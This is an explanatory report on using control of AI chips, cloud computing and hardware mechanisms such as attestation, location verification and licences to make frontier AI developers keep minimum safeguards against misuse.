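# Using control of AI chips and cloud computing to enforce minimum safeguards against misuse

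## Chips, clouds and misuse safeguards

Control of compute is a proposed way to enforce rules on AI developers. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips that work together in data centres. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need tens of thousands of these chips, and few companies design, make or rent them out. Under the proposal, these companies, or the governments that regulate them, would deny chips and data-centre capacity to any developer without minimum safeguards, the basic protections that every frontier developer would have to maintain against misuse such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

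Chips attract this interest because training data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are harder to police. They are information, which people can easily copy and hide on a disk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that set compute apart. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller or a state can withhold advanced chips. It is quantifiable, because people can count the arithmetic operations in a training run. How far these properties hold in practice depends on who makes the chips and who ends up with them.

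### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmakers use lithography machines to project an AI chip's pattern onto a disc of silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is less than a tenth of that used in the previous generation of machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV machines, and Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, puts its market share at 100 percent. ASML makes few of them each year; The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine* gives a target of at least 60 standard machines for 2026, 36 percent more than in 2025.

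ASML's customers include the foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan took 72.5 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, had 5.4 percent. These figures cover every kind of chip, including cheap parts for televisions, so they are only a rough guide to shares of AI chip production. Demand for AI processors kept several of TSMC's advanced production lines fully booked. Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC at that level. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that both had products from 2-nanometre processes, the newest generation, on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did. Those first products were laptop and phone processors, not AI chips.

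A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so each AI chip sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM market has three suppliers and no settled leader. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports Counterpoint Research's revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50 percent for SK hynix (down from 64 percent a year earlier), 33 percent for Samsung and 18 percent for the American firm Micron. Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix since then. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein inferred these figures indirectly from Korean export statistics.

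A finished chip usually carries the name of its designer, which owns no factory and orders the chip from the foundry. Nvidia is the leading designer. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's chips make up over 60 percent of total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Some sources give Nvidia a higher share; Gizmodo puts its competitors' share at only 10 percent. That figure covers only graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. It excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which do the same work with a different design.

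Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then build the chips into servers. This stage involves more firms than the earlier stages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that a chip is first used in a data centre between half a quarter and two quarters after it is sold. The cloud company CoreWeave once took about three months for installation alone, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025.

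The owners of data centres are at the end of the chain. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of the companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It ranks Google first, mainly because of Google's own TPUs. But the hyperscalers accounted for only about half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025. The other buyers included smaller cloud companies, Elon Musk's xAI and customers in China.

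A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny it to others. EUV lithography is the clearest case, and the United States and its allies already restrict exports of both EUV equipment and AI chips to China. In response, Chinese firms are building their own supply. Ansari regards the present concentration of chipmaking as an opportunity that is shrinking.

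### How a developer gets its compute

Developers get access to these chips in several ways, which differ in who controls the machine. The simplest is to use chips that a parent company owns, as Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired) mostly do. They share these chips with the rest of the business. Epoch AI estimates, with wide uncertainty, that DeepMind used a little under half of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025, while the rest served cloud customers, advertising and other products.

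A developer can also lease a whole site. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Similarly, Amazon owns the Project Rainier campus in Indiana but built it for Anthropic, presumably its only large user.

More often the developer rents machines in a data centre that the provider runs. A customer renting a bare machine gets the entire physical server and installs its own operating system. With a virtual machine, the customer works on top of a layer of the provider's software, so the provider can observe more and switch off more. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, reportedly on long contracts. Epoch AI counts such rented capacity without separating bare machines from virtual ones.

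The last route is the managed model service, in which the provider runs the developer's model on its own machines and customers send their requests to the provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models this way, and Microsoft also offers OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that these services accounted for roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and that the capacity on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models is at most about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI itself rents. The developer may have no operational control over the provider's machines.

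The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers it tracks. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022.

| Developer | Million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% range) | Main sources of compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
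| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave; site lease from SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Parent company; contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) | Parent company; probably some rented from Oracle |

The totals have grown a good deal since. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, cited by Epoch AI. By mid-2026, SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites, with about 1.1 million left for SpaceXAI after the lease to Anthropic.

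Several of these companies supply, buy from and compete with one another. Google designs chips, trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic, and from October 2026 it also rents 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that duties on compute providers also cover firms that supply only themselves, so that a developer could not escape a rule by classing its use as internal. Their definition of a compute provider excludes managed model services, because the customer gets a finished model and not the hardware.

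### Training, weights and inference

A developer uses compute for two different jobs, the first of which is training. During training, chips process a very large body of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and some laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOP.

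The time such a run takes is the total number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each, and the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. An H100 performs at most 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that, an assumption for illustration, 100,000 H100s finish 10^26 operations in about 15 days and 16,000 need about three months. Both times double in 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast on this chip. The chips must exchange results constantly during the run, so developers had to put the chips for a large run together in one place, as Heim and colleagues noted in 2024.

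Training produces a file of weights. Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s in 2024, has 405 billion of them. At one byte per weight, the file is 405 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. Anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

Running the finished model is called inference, or serving when the developer does it for users. Inference starts after training and continues for as long as anyone offers the model. Each request needs little compute, but the total is substantial. About half of the compute that OpenAI paid for in 2025 went to research and development, including training, and most of the other half went to serving users. Different servers can handle different requests without exchanging data, so the work can be spread across many data centres, far from the training site and managed by other companies.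 A company can therefore train a model on one provider's chips and serve it on those of three others, and a provider that supplied chips only for training has no physical control over the serving.

### The main safeguards, and where they act

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people from using a model for serious harm. The main ones apply at different stages of a model's development and use.

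| Safeguard | What it does | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Keeps dangerous technical material out of the training data | Training |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Training |
| Input and output filters | Check requests and answers with separate software and block the harmful ones | Serving system |
| Account monitoring | Searches for patterns of misuse across many requests, so that staff can suspend the user | Serving system |
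| Identity checks and restricted access | Reserve the riskiest abilities for users whom the developer has vetted | Serving system |
| Weight security | Keeps thieves and unauthorised staff from copying the weights | Stored weights |

Data filtering and refusal training shape the weights themselves, so their effects remain when the weights are copied, although someone who holds the weights can often undo refusal training with a modest amount of further training. Filters, monitoring and identity checks are separate from the model. The developer can improve them at any time without retraining, but they protect only the copies that run behind them. If someone steals the weights, or the developer publishes them, the new holder can leave these protections out.

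Weight security therefore supports all the other safeguards, and it is the only one in which a compute provider already plays a direct part. When a model is on rented machines, its weights are in the provider's building, behind its locks and network defences. Heim and colleagues describe the responsibility as shared, because a provider's defences could fail if the developer is careless with its own access. They also want the protection to cover algorithms and training data.

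### Why the least protected model matters

Suppose that five developers offer models of about equal ability, any of which could help a person plan a cyberattack. Four of them block 99 of every 100 harmful requests and the fifth blocks 50. The average is about 89, but a malicious user can try each model in turn, or read online which developer is lax, and then use the one that blocks only half of his harmful requests. If the other four improve from 99 to 99.9, nothing changes for him, because he can still use the fifth. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

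An unprotected model matters less if it is too weak to offer more than a search engine would, so the concern is with models near the frontier. Some users will also stay with the service they know, and careful developers' safeguards still matter for them. But the people who would do the most damage are probably also the most willing to look for a less protected model.

The small number of frontier developers makes minimum safeguards both more valuable and more feasible. A common minimum might cover most of the models that matter, and a single holdout could undo much of its effect. If there were hundreds of frontier developers, at least one would nearly always be lax, and a regulator could hardly watch them all. Developers also have a commercial reason not to adopt strict safeguards before their competitors do, because filters use compute and sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys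 paying customers.

The few developers that have to meet the minimum safeguards depend on an even smaller number of firms for EUV machines, advanced chips and memory, and in several cases for data centres. Could those suppliers, or governments acting through them, impose the safeguards on a developer that would not adopt them voluntarily?

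## The case for making safeguards a condition of renting compute

The most developed proposal assigns enforcement to compute providers, the companies that rent out AI computing capacity. Providers would refuse to rent a developer enough capacity to train or serve a frontier model until it showed that it met the rules. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, co-wrote the three papers from 2023 and 2024 that contain most of the argument. In these papers, misuse safeguards are one of several things a government might demand, alongside cybersecurity, reports of large training runs and compliance with export controls.

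### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case. It describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, as Ansari does, and adds that the supply chain is concentrated.

Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Satellites can spot most sites of that size, though an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Satellite images don't show what models are inside, so a government needs the owner to report who is using the machines.

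Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, so a government that wants to deny someone access has to work through the holder. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they accessed remotely. Export rules did not stop them from renting these chips because the rules covered only sales.

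Counting the operations used to train a model is easier than judging from that count how dangerous the model is. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10^23 operations for its training, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute controls could fail against a small, specialised model that was dangerous, and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability each year. They reply that the most capable models of the day will still need the most compute, so the controls will continue to cover those models.

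The concentrated supply chain strengthens the other three properties, since a government has to deal with only a handful of firms. But controls may erode this concentration, because they give China more reason to build its own supply.

### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must identify their customers and who owns them, and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for American compute providers. These would cover only customers that buy compute on the scale of a frontier training run.

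They suggest an initial threshold equal to the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models in 2023. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so few customers would reach the threshold, and those that did could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly, lowering it as algorithms improved or raising it if society became better at coping with the risks.

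Providers could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's code or data, because they already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Orders of this size usually involve a negotiated contract, so the provider could do the check before supplying the compute. If the total was uncertain, the provider would keep a running count, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. It would end the customer's access if the count reached the threshold before the customer had passed the check.

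The check would resemble a thorough bank application. The provider would record the customer's company registration, directors and board members, and the name, nationality, home address and identity number of everyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it, and record each decision to grant or refuse access.

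Providers would have to report some customers to the government. Warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having close ties to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, and requesting far more compute than the leading models at the time need. The government could then order the provider to pause or end the service.

Misuse safeguards are only a small part of this first version, which was mainly meant to close a gap in export controls. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Egan and Heim suggest that if the government made these binding, a provider could seek confirmation that a customer was following them before granting access. This would be a much weaker check than testing the safeguards.

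American regulators left the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules largely unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Egan and Heim conclude that compute providers would also have to face substantial penalties.

### Four roles for the provider

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, extends the provider's duties from identity checks to four roles. The table includes their 2024 assessment of how feasible each role was.

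| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects the weights, algorithms and data on its premises | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against state-backed ones |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on who used how much compute, and when | High, since billing already requires much of the data |
| Verifying | Checks who the customer is and whether its use matches its declarations | Likely for identity, type of work and amount of compute; finer details require access to the customer's code or data |
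| Enforcing | Slows, limits or ends access | High for a whole account; not yet possible for a single model without access to code or data |

Record keeping is passive and mostly useful after an incident, when investigators want to know who trained or ran a model. Verification requires the provider to actively look for discrepancies. Heim and colleagues separate verification from enforcement because a provider might cut off a customer based on information from the police, or find a violation that deserves only a fine.

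The proposal would require a developer to get permission at two points. A provider would withhold compute for a training run above the threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained its approval. Before release, the developer would have to show a further approval, which could depend on how the model performed in evaluations. Most misuse safeguards would come under this second approval, because they are part of the system that serves the model to users, which may not exist during training.

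Sastry and colleagues would leave the decisions to regulators and use providers only to carry them out, because a provider earns money from every customer it accepts.

### From application to suspension

The papers describe these parts separately, so an invented example may help show how they might fit together. Suppose the law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, a regulator has defined the minimum safeguards, and a developer called Halden wants to train a new model.

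Halden asks a provider for 100,000 H100s for four months. At 40 percent of their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, these chips could perform about 8 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the rule applies. The provider checks Halden's registration, owners and funding. It can refuse Halden at this stage for its own reasons, as it could any customer. It must tell the government if Halden fits a high-risk profile.

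Halden next sends the regulator a risk assessment, a plan for protecting the weights and a description of the misuse safeguards it intends to build. The regulator approves a training run of up to 5 × 10^26 operations. The provider confirms that the approval is genuine and gives Halden access to the chips, but has no role in deciding whether the plan is good enough.

During training, the provider adds up Halden's chip-hours and checks that the machines' activity is consistent with the declared run. (How much a provider can observe is a difficult question.) If Halden reaches the approved limit and wants to continue, it must ask the regulator, and the provider pauses the run until the regulator agrees.

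Halden then plans to serve the finished model from the data centres of three providers. An independent auditor tests the model's refusals, filters and account monitoring, and the regulator decides whether the results meet the minimum. Each provider must see the regulator's approval before it supplies large-scale capacity.

Six months later, outside researchers discover that Halden has switched off its output filters for some customers to save money. The providers have probably not noticed, because the filters are part of Halden's own software. The regulator investigates, and could ask the providers to reduce Halden's capacity in the meantime if the danger seemed urgent. It finds a breach and orders Halden to restore the filters. Halden ignores the order, so the regulator orders a suspension and all three providers block its account. Halden can appeal, and it regains access once the auditor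 confirms that the filters work.

The regulator makes nearly all the important judgements under this scheme, so it needs the expertise to assess safeguards and the legal power to act on its conclusions. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the US government would need new authority to make providers halt training runs or deployments, and they call for a process of appeal and correction.

### Why involve the provider at all

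If a regulator has to judge the safeguards anyway, it could simply order developers to adopt them and fine those that refuse. Supporters of conditional access expect such rules to exist but doubt they would be enough.

One reason to make safeguards a condition of renting compute is that the condition applies before any harm, while a fine usually comes after it, and some harms are hard to reverse. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy of a trained model runs on relatively little compute, so a government could not realistically find every copy after a theft or a public release. A single use of one copy might be enough to produce the design of a dangerous pathogen, which others could then pass on. Before training, however, the developer still needs tens of thousands of chips in a place that a government can find.

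The provider is also a second source of information. Without it, regulators depend largely on what developers report about themselves, and Heim and colleagues expect developers to have growing incentives to obscure the facts. A customer cannot easily falsify a provider's billing records. There are also few customers to watch. In a 2023 interview, *on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim guessed that probably fewer than 30 actors in the world were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time.

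Rental conditions could also reach foreign developers. A company with no office or assets in the United States can ignore an American fine, but it may still want to rent American machines. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, spring 2026) gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This came to light only when Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. The example supports identity checks in general better than it supports Egan and Heim's version, since a university's use could easily fall below a frontier threshold.

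Finally, a provider can reduce, pause or end a customer's access at any time, and restore it later, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export or control what the buyer does with it. Egan and Heim therefore prefer supervised renting to a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese customers, which they think would push those customers towards other suppliers.

This ability to cut off service is probably the strongest argument for the scheme, but it is fully effective only when the developer and the provider are separate companies. Of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, only OpenAI and Anthropic mainly use other companies' machines. The parent companies of the other three would have to cut off their own laboratories.

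### What the authors concede

Heim and colleagues include companies that supply their own compute in their scheme, but they see unusually strong incentives for false reporting when one firm, or two firms with close financial ties, would profit from the model. To counter this, they propose protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections and perhaps licences for compute providers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests acting further up the supply chain, by making access to the newest AI chips depend on joining a regulatory scheme. That would cover developers with their own data centres, although a seller could do little about chips it had already delivered.

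Customers might also divide their work to stay under the threshold. Bank customers did this when deposits of more than $10,000 triggered a report, and Congress eventually made it a crime. Heim and colleagues think it would be harder with compute. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times the training compute of the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer training a next-generation model would have to split the work among more than ten providers. But two or three providers would be enough for a model only slightly above the threshold. To catch such a developer, providers would have to compare their records, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) also concludes. Exchanging customer information with competitors may raise antitrust problems.

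If the United States adopted the scheme alone, some customers would move to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues therefore want an international agreement and suggest that the United States and its partners could sell advanced chips only to countries that apply similar oversight. They concede that restricting sales could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead in chips.

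Sastry and colleagues are the most worried about abuse. Records of who is training what would attract spies, and an official who can withhold compute has power over a whole industry. Large companies might try to use that power against smaller rivals. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, reserving these controls for risks that justify action in advance, and reviewing the rules periodically. Its 19 co-authors disagree about which of its proposals would be desirable at all.

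### Developments since 2024

The original proposals assumed that training was a distinct event of measurable size. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* still called training compute the most suitable measure for identifying models that need scrutiny, but added the word "currently". Since then, developers have improved results by letting models compute for longer when answering. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that this could undermine rules based on training compute. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim said that the distinction between training and deployment will become increasingly fuzzy because existing models now produce data and feedback for training new ones.

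An approval for one training run is hard to administer if nobody can say where the run begins and ends. A regulator could instead require approval for any customer renting more than a certain number of chips at one time, whatever it used them for. This would be simpler to check, but it would also cover large customers that have nothing to do with frontier models.

*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that identity checks suit a few large customers with long training jobs, whereas a model in use receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from other software. This is less of a problem for conditional access, because the provider's customer is the developer, who deals with the users. It would become a serious problem if the rules required providers to search the content of requests for misuse. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring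 on that scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with technology to protect privacy.

Some later proposals are stricter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make providers refuse frontier-scale compute to every unverified user, and could link user verification to a licensing system or a mechanism for pausing AI development altogether.

In American policy, however, the argument for checking cloud customers now rests mainly on competition with China. Heim and colleagues based their American plan on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* argues for identity checks because they would keep Chinese entities from using restricted chips remotely. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such access. Export controls give providers a reason to find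 out who their customers are, but a customer can pass an identity check without having any misuse safeguards.

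## The case for enforcing rules in the chips themselves

A scheme that depends on compute providers fails if a provider won't refuse a paying customer, if the developer owns its machines, or if the provider is in a country that ignores the rules. Some researchers therefore want to build the rules into the hardware. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or server that reports on, verifies or limits how people use it, whoever owns it.

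*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) accepts that cloud providers could check compliance within one country, but is more concerned with agreements between rival states. There may be no company or agency that both sides would allow to inspect their AI programmes, but a chip that both had examined could check compliance instead.

### Shavit's weight snapshots

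*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early version of the idea. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, would copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. The owner would keep this snapshot, and the chip would store a hash of it, a short code that in practice only that snapshot can produce. The developer would also keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

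Inspectors would later choose chips at random, read the stored hashes and ask the developer for matching transcripts. They would then use a computer cluster both sides trusted to test whether each transcript could have produced the snapshot. They would learn what kind of training had taken place without taking away the developer's data or weights.

This would need few inspections. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,000 of them for a year, enough at full speed for a run of just over 10^26 operations. Each inspection has a 4 percent chance of picking one of those chips. The chance that n inspections all miss is 0.96^n, which falls below 10 percent at the 57th inspection. Shavit puts the number at 60 a year, because about one chip in 20 would have no recent snapshot.

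Inspectors could check data filtering and refusal training in this way, since both happen during training. But the developer might copy the weights before the inspectors arrived, and anyone with a copy could run the model on consumer chips, which Shavit deliberately leaves unmonitored. Later proposals therefore include ways to prevent violations as well as detect them.

### Remote attestation

Most of these proposals build on remote attestation, a signed statement that shows an outsider which hardware and software a machine is using. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Each chip has a secret key, and the outsider has the matching public key. The chip computes a hash of the software loaded on it and signs the hash with the secret key. The outsider uses the public key to check that the chip signed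 it, then compares the hash with that of the approved software. Changing even one character of the software produces a different hash.

The measurement should take place in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates code and data even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 already has one, which Nvidia sells as "confidential computing" for customers who don't want a cloud company to read their data. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, noted that it did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. In April 2026 Ansari still considered the feature better suited to small checks than to a training run on thousands of chips.

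Attestation could confirm that a server has loaded the approved version of a model, with its refusal training intact, and in principle the approved filters too. It can't show that these safeguards work, because a hash only identifies a file, so someone still has to test the model and put it on the approved list. Someone else has to act if a developer fails to produce a signed attestation.

### Location from signal delay

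Response times can also show roughly where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and the answer arrives t milliseconds later, the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is closer to 100 × t kilometres.

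If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer after 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres. An answer from the Chinese island of Hainan, more than 1,800 kilometres away, would take at least 12 milliseconds. An answer that takes 15 milliseconds could come from Hainan or from a chip in Singapore on a slow connection, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Each answer time places the chip within a circle around the server, and with several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. The chip signs each answer with its secret key so that another computer can't answer for it.

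*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test of this calculation. Given the measured delays, nine of 11 false locations around the world were physically impossible. The other two were consistent with the delays, as was the true location. One of the 169 measuring points had to be excluded because its recorded location was wrong.

Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* estimates that a full system would cost under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, and could be ready in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years.

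Nvidia has its own monitoring software, which customers can choose to install. PC Gamer reported that it would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better attestation features than earlier ones. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could implement such tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

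Sources differ on how easily a smuggler could cheat. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can only add delay, which widens the circle in which the chip could be and looks suspicious. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a smuggler with a private fibre line could also shorten the delay. Both can be right, because no signal can travel faster than light, but ordinary internet connections are much slower than that. If a system assumes ordinary speeds to get a tighter estimate, a faster line will make the chip seem closer than it is.

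A smuggler could also extract the secret key and leave a decoy behind to answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to prevent this by identifying the chip from tiny manufacturing differences. In their test, parts of the chip try to update a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. On 24 Nvidia H200s, the test identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they ran it twice and kept the better match, it was right every time.

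That result is promising, but the sample is small and timing remains a problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while moving a chip 1,000 kilometres delays the answer by only about 10 milliseconds over fibre. A smuggler who made the test run 0.4 percent faster could hide the move. Tee and Happel acknowledge this kind of attack but have not yet shown that their test resists it.

Location verification helps keep chips away from people who have not accepted the rules, which leaves less for the other mechanisms to cover. It doesn't enforce any misuse safeguard itself, because a chip can be where it should be and still serve a model with no filters.

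### Licences that expire

A more forceful approach is to make the chip stop working unless someone renews its licence. The licence is a small file, signed by an authority such as a regulator, that lets a particular chip do a set amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it computes, and slows or stops when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing because the chip needs no internet connection between renewals.

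Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already uses a similar technique to sell processors with features that customers pay to unlock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes further by proposing thousands of separate licence checks throughout the chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each check needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 checks would use 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

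Licences could enforce any misuse safeguard, but only indirectly. In the invented example of Halden, the developer that switched off its filters, the regulator had to get three providers to block Halden's account. With licences, the regulator could decline to renew Halden's. This would work even if Halden owned its chips and kept them abroad.

However, a licence gives a regulator only imprecise control. A three-month licence could let Halden go on without filters for up to three months, but if licences last only a day, a fault in the licensing system could quickly stop every chip that depends on it. Withholding the licence for a chip in a shared data centre would also stop whatever other customers run on it, so a regulator might hesitate to do so.

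Whoever holds the key that signs the licences controls the chips. *Resourced Authority* (2026) suggests that a regulator or an independent agent could hold the key, or that several parties could share it so that none could act alone. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist a system that lets the United States switch off their data centres. Sharing the key among several governments might reassure them, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

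### A processor that checks the rules

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and Petrie and colleagues expanded it in a three-part report. The design adds a guarantee processor and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a second, simpler processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data passing between them. The enclosure surrounds both processor and chip. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

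The guarantee processor can keep a signed record of what the AI chip does. For example, if three chips contribute to a training run, each records how many operations it performed. The processors can then add these counts and certify that the run stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact total or anything about the model. They can also block work that breaks a rule. Firmware updates would change the rules as the technology developed, but only with the approval of an agreed party, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a majority of several states.

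The application most relevant to misuse safeguards is what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. The model's weights would leave the chip only in encrypted form, and only approved flexHEG devices could decrypt them. Those devices would run the model only with its required safeguards in place. A customer in another country could use the model privately on its own machines, but could not copy the weights or remove the filters. This would both secure the weights and enforce the filters, which none of the simpler mechanisms can do alone.

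Even this system can't recognise misuse. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for weaknesses. The computation is the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. The hardware could confirm that a filter is running, but people would have to decide what it should block. Identity checks and account monitoring depend on information about users that the chip doesn't have.

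Petrie and colleagues think some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, but they doubt Dalrymple's original vision, in which the chip would enforce all the rules by itself and authorities would not need to know where it was. Many safety rules are too vague for a processor to check, and early devices would need occasional inspections.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms, including some that work outside the chip, on a four-point scale based on published research. The table gives examples. Some mechanisms have versions at more than one level.

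| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Provider billing records; suspension of cloud accounts; inspections of data centres; export controls |
| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Location verification by signal delay; a register of chips; customer identity checks |
| Requires research and development | Counting operations on the chip; off-switches; flexHEG; attestation that could withstand a hostile state |
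| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed; limits built into chips on how many can work together |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most useful for an international treaty are mostly the least mature. Inspections are an exception because they suit a treaty well and are possible today. For rules within one country, Ansari gives better ratings to billing records, identity checks and account suspension, which all depend on the cloud provider. A government that wanted minimum safeguards from its own developers would have little reason to wait for new chips, except to cover companies with their own data centres.

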